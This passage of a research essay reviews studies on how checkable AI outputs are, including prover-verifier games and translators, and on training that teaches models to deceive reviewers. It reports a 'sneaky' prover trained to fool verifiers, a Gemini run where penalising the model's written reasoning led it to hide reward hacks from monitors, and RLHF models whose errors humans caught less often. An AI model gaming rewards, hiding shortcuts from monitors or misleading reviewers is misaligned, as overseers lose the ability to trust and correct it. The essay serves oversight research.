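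Perfect completeness means a success rate of 100% and an over-rejection rate of zero. Perfect soundness means a catch rate of 100% against an author who hides errors on purpose, which is much harder than catching honest mistakes. No real model meets either condition, so the researchers looked for approximations.

Training proceeded in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers.
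2. Train the prover with reinforcement learning, telling it each time to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role favors correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role favors incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start both models again from their original state.

An example from OpenAI shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round set up the problem correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five to get Shawna's, then multiplied by five again to get 75. Its arithmetic was correct, but its setup didn't match the question.

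Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than before training, and its solutions were just as legible.

The checkable model was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI says the checkable model achieved half the improvement of the other model, which implies that both started from about 40%.

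A 20-point drop in accuracy is large, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much review improves. Suppose reviewers of the correctness-only model catch 50% of its wrong solutions and reject 20% of its right ones (these figures are invented). By the formula for accepted work, about 13.5% of the solutions they accept are wrong. To match that error rate with the checkable model, while still rejecting 20% of right solutions, reviewers would have to catch about 81% of its wrong ones. They would also accept fewer correct solutions, 48 per 100 problems instead of 64.

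### Reasons to doubt the size of the tax

Part of the 20 points may come from the reward that Kirchner and colleagues chose. Any solution that scored below average with the verifier received the same fixed penalty, whether it was right or wrong, so the helpful prover was sometimes penalized for a correct answer. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier identify which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics.

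The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training went well when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable and produced weak, illegible provers when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

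The paper acknowledges a more basic reason why its estimate may be too pessimistic. The prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier read, so training it to be checkable also limited how it could think. The paper suggests letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its work into a legible justification.

One of their human studies also had design flaws, which they admit. In this pilot, ten contractors judged solutions from successive rounds in order over about a month, with a limit of one minute per solution, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between rounds. The finding that people became worse at spotting later sneaky solutions comes from this pilot. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random, but it used ordinary mistakes by the helpful prover. The evidence that the method protects people against deliberate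 deception is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps them with ordinary mistakes.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested giving the two jobs to separate models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check.

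This required a different definition of completeness. Under Kim and Lee's definition, the verifier must accept the solution whenever it is correct, but the solution does not have to be correct every time. A model can therefore be fully checkable and still fail often, as long as its failures are easy to recognize. Kim and Lee also require faithfulness, meaning the translator gives the same answer as the solver.

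They measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable together | 22.3% |

Using the translator reduced the number of correct answers by about one across the whole test, while training one model for both goals lowered accuracy by 34.7 percentage points. The design nearly guarantees that the translator's loss is small, because training penalized the translator for changing the solver's answers, and it kept 99.8% of them.

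The experiment does not establish how much easier the translations were to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that a sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The models were also small and old, with about 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

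The joint method may also have done badly because, as Kim and Lee point out, their version did not let the model reason before writing its proof. The translator didn't need to, since the solver had in effect done that reasoning for it. The tax might be much smaller if a single model could think privately and then write a checkable proof.

Using a translator also risks making wrong answers look convincing. When the solver was wrong, the reward penalized translations that convinced the verifier more than average, but it penalized less convincing ones even more. The translator therefore had little reason to let a wrong solution look doubtful. An experiment with human reviewers would need to measure what share of the solver's errors they catch before and after translation, since clearer text could either expose an error or hide it.

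### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is usually far longer than the solution a reviewer receives, and results about one may not apply to the other.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They introduced a measure called transfer utility, which records how much a trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer:

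1. Take a trace that led a strong model to a correct answer.
2. Cut it off after a certain percentage of its steps.
3. Give the problem and the partial trace to a weaker model and let it finish.
4. Repeat with longer and longer parts of the trace, and average the weaker model's accuracy over all the lengths.

If the weaker model were right 20% of the time with a quarter of the trace, 40% with half, 60% with three quarters and 80% with all of it, the transfer utility would be 50%. This assumes that the weaker model gets stuck when the trace is missing steps.

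Models with higher accuracy tended to have lower transfer utility. The correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh of 12 for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the highest accuracy outside the GPT-OSS family (70%), ranked first and third.

The published interval for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, makes it look more certain than it is, because there are many thousands of traces but only 12 models. The correlation between the models' rankings by overall accuracy and by transfer utility is about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

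The correlation also compares models of different capability, since they differ in size, developer and training data. Comparing three pairs of models, each from a single family, removes some of these differences. In each pair, the more accurate model ranked one or two places lower for transfer. That fits a trade-off, but all three pairs would show this pattern by chance one time in eight.

A trace that helps a weak model finish a problem may not help it find a mistake, so Roytburg and colleagues separately asked small models to judge whether traces were right or wrong. On mathematics, when the traces came from models with higher transfer utility, the small models had higher catch rates and their flags were more often correct. On logic problems with inserted errors, their flags were more often correct, but catch rates did not improve. On graduate-level science questions, no benefit remained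 after controlling for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

This work involved no human readers and excluded leading commercial models, whose developers show only summaries of the reasoning. Users of those models already read text separate from the reasoning itself.

Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable or exists because nobody has trained these models for legibility. They examined reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, and found that among correct answers the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. A developer who trained with such scores would have no reason to expect more helpful reasoning.

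### A penalty on what the model writes

Rewarding a model for clearer or more honest reasoning can go wrong, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for that model, and a longer company report describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

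Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

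In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though not necessarily the increase in hacking. The run was small and not part of training any production model.

The reasoning became less useful for catching shortcuts, though it would have looked cleaner to a reader. This failure differs from the one in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where solutions were hard to read because no reward acted on the text. With Google's model, a reward that did act on the text led the reasoning to omit some of the shortcuts.

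Kirchner and colleagues warned that pressure on a model's reasoning could encourage it to hide its intent, and gave this as another argument for a separate translator. With one, a developer can train the presentation for readability and leave the original reasoning alone, so someone can still compare the two.

### Training for a reviewer's approval

A developer could also reward outputs that reviewers approve. Approval rises when the agent succeeds more often or when reviewers reject good work less often. But it also rises when the catch rate falls, so training rewards the agent for errors that reviewers don't notice.

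*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens in practice with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, which people had three minutes to judge. In the other, it wrote a short program, which people had ten minutes to run and test.

Human judgments are too slow to use directly during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they used reward models trained on human verdicts. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. The full sets averaged 34 tests.

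| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The people who judged the programs missed more errors in the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

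After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the original model put its faulty logic in a small function, where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model wrote nested loops instead. Its program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

Counting only problems that both models got wrong makes the catch rates fairer to compare, but the models still made different errors. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of the fall in the catch rate therefore comes from errors that are harder to spot, and some from less readable code. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but planting the same errors in both models' programs would make that possible.

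When Wen and colleagues trained with the true measure of correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. A coding agent's reward usually comes from tests, so the effect of training may depend heavily on how complete those tests are. If they cover only simple cases, the agent can earn full reward with code that fails on harder ones, and a reviewer who tries similar cases will miss the same faults. But complete tests are not enough to keep outputs legible. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, solutions became unreadable even though the grader checked them against the correct answers.

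### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of this work and got the opposite result. They found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. Training under these conditions therefore rewarded the model for being persuasive and gave it little chance to learn the right answers.

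They restored the stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of it gaming the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but still didn't game the reward. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result.

The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the study limited information on purpose, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is true of many reviews, but it is a less convincing description of model training, since a competent developer would try to give the model enough information to solve its tasks.

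The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programs, Chandna and colleagues only inspected the code and data. They found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and the model could write no more than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per program. This limit may have encouraged dense code with few helper functions, so part of the drop in readability may be an artifact of the limit.

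People missed more errors in the trained model's programs. The replication doesn't change that measurement, but it casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original study shows how strong the effect is in practice.

### What carries over to agents' code changes

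No published experiment appears to have trained the same coding agent with and without a reward for reviewability and then measured how many errors people caught. Wen and colleagues come closest, but their model wrote short contest programs from scratch. An agent that changes an existing project also has to follow the project's conventions, limit the scope of its edits and describe them.

Comparisons of successive models give some evidence against a general trade-off between success and reviewability. METR's maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, so a newer model can write cleaner patches without doing worse on the tests. But in Goel and colleagues' study of long tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

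Neither pattern settles the question, because capability differs between the models. Consider two generations of a model, with invented figures:

| | Trained for success only | Trained for success and reviewability |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% success, 50% caught | 50% success, 70% caught |
| Newer model | 85% success, 60% caught | 80% success, 80% caught |

Training for reviewability as well as success lowers success by 10 percentage points in the older model and 5 in the newer one. Comparing only the two models trained for success alone could hide this trade-off, because the newer one scores higher on both measures. The newer model trained for both goals also beats either version of the older one on both measures, so progress in capability can more than offset the lost success without removing the trade-off.

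For code, the size of the tax probably depends on which feature of the change the developer wants to improve:

| Feature | How an agent could improve it after solving the task | Risk to success |
|---|---|---|
| Description and evidence | Write them after the code is final | None, if the code stays the same |
| Division into commits | Split the finished change | None, if the parts add up to the same code |
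| Names, structure and helper functions | Rewrite the code and rerun the tests | The rewriting may introduce errors |
| Size and scope | Remove edits that the task did not need | The agent may remove something necessary |

The first two rows are close to Kim and Lee's translator, because the agent can change the presentation without changing the solution. Splitting a finished change worked this way in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the parts added up to the original patch. A developer could reward such improvements separately without lowering the success rate, though this would take more computing time.

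The other rows are harder because the code is both the solution and what the reviewer reads. A mathematician can ignore the prover's messy working once there is a valid proof, but a project has to merge the code itself. Some tasks need large changes no matter how well the agent presents them, and a crude reward for short diffs encourages agents to write dense code and leave out tests.

Rewriting can still help. Once its patch passes the tests, a coding agent could split the code into smaller functions and compare the code's outputs before and after the split, as in Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment on program repair. The rewrite could then reduce success only by changing behavior in ways that neither the tests nor the comparison detects.
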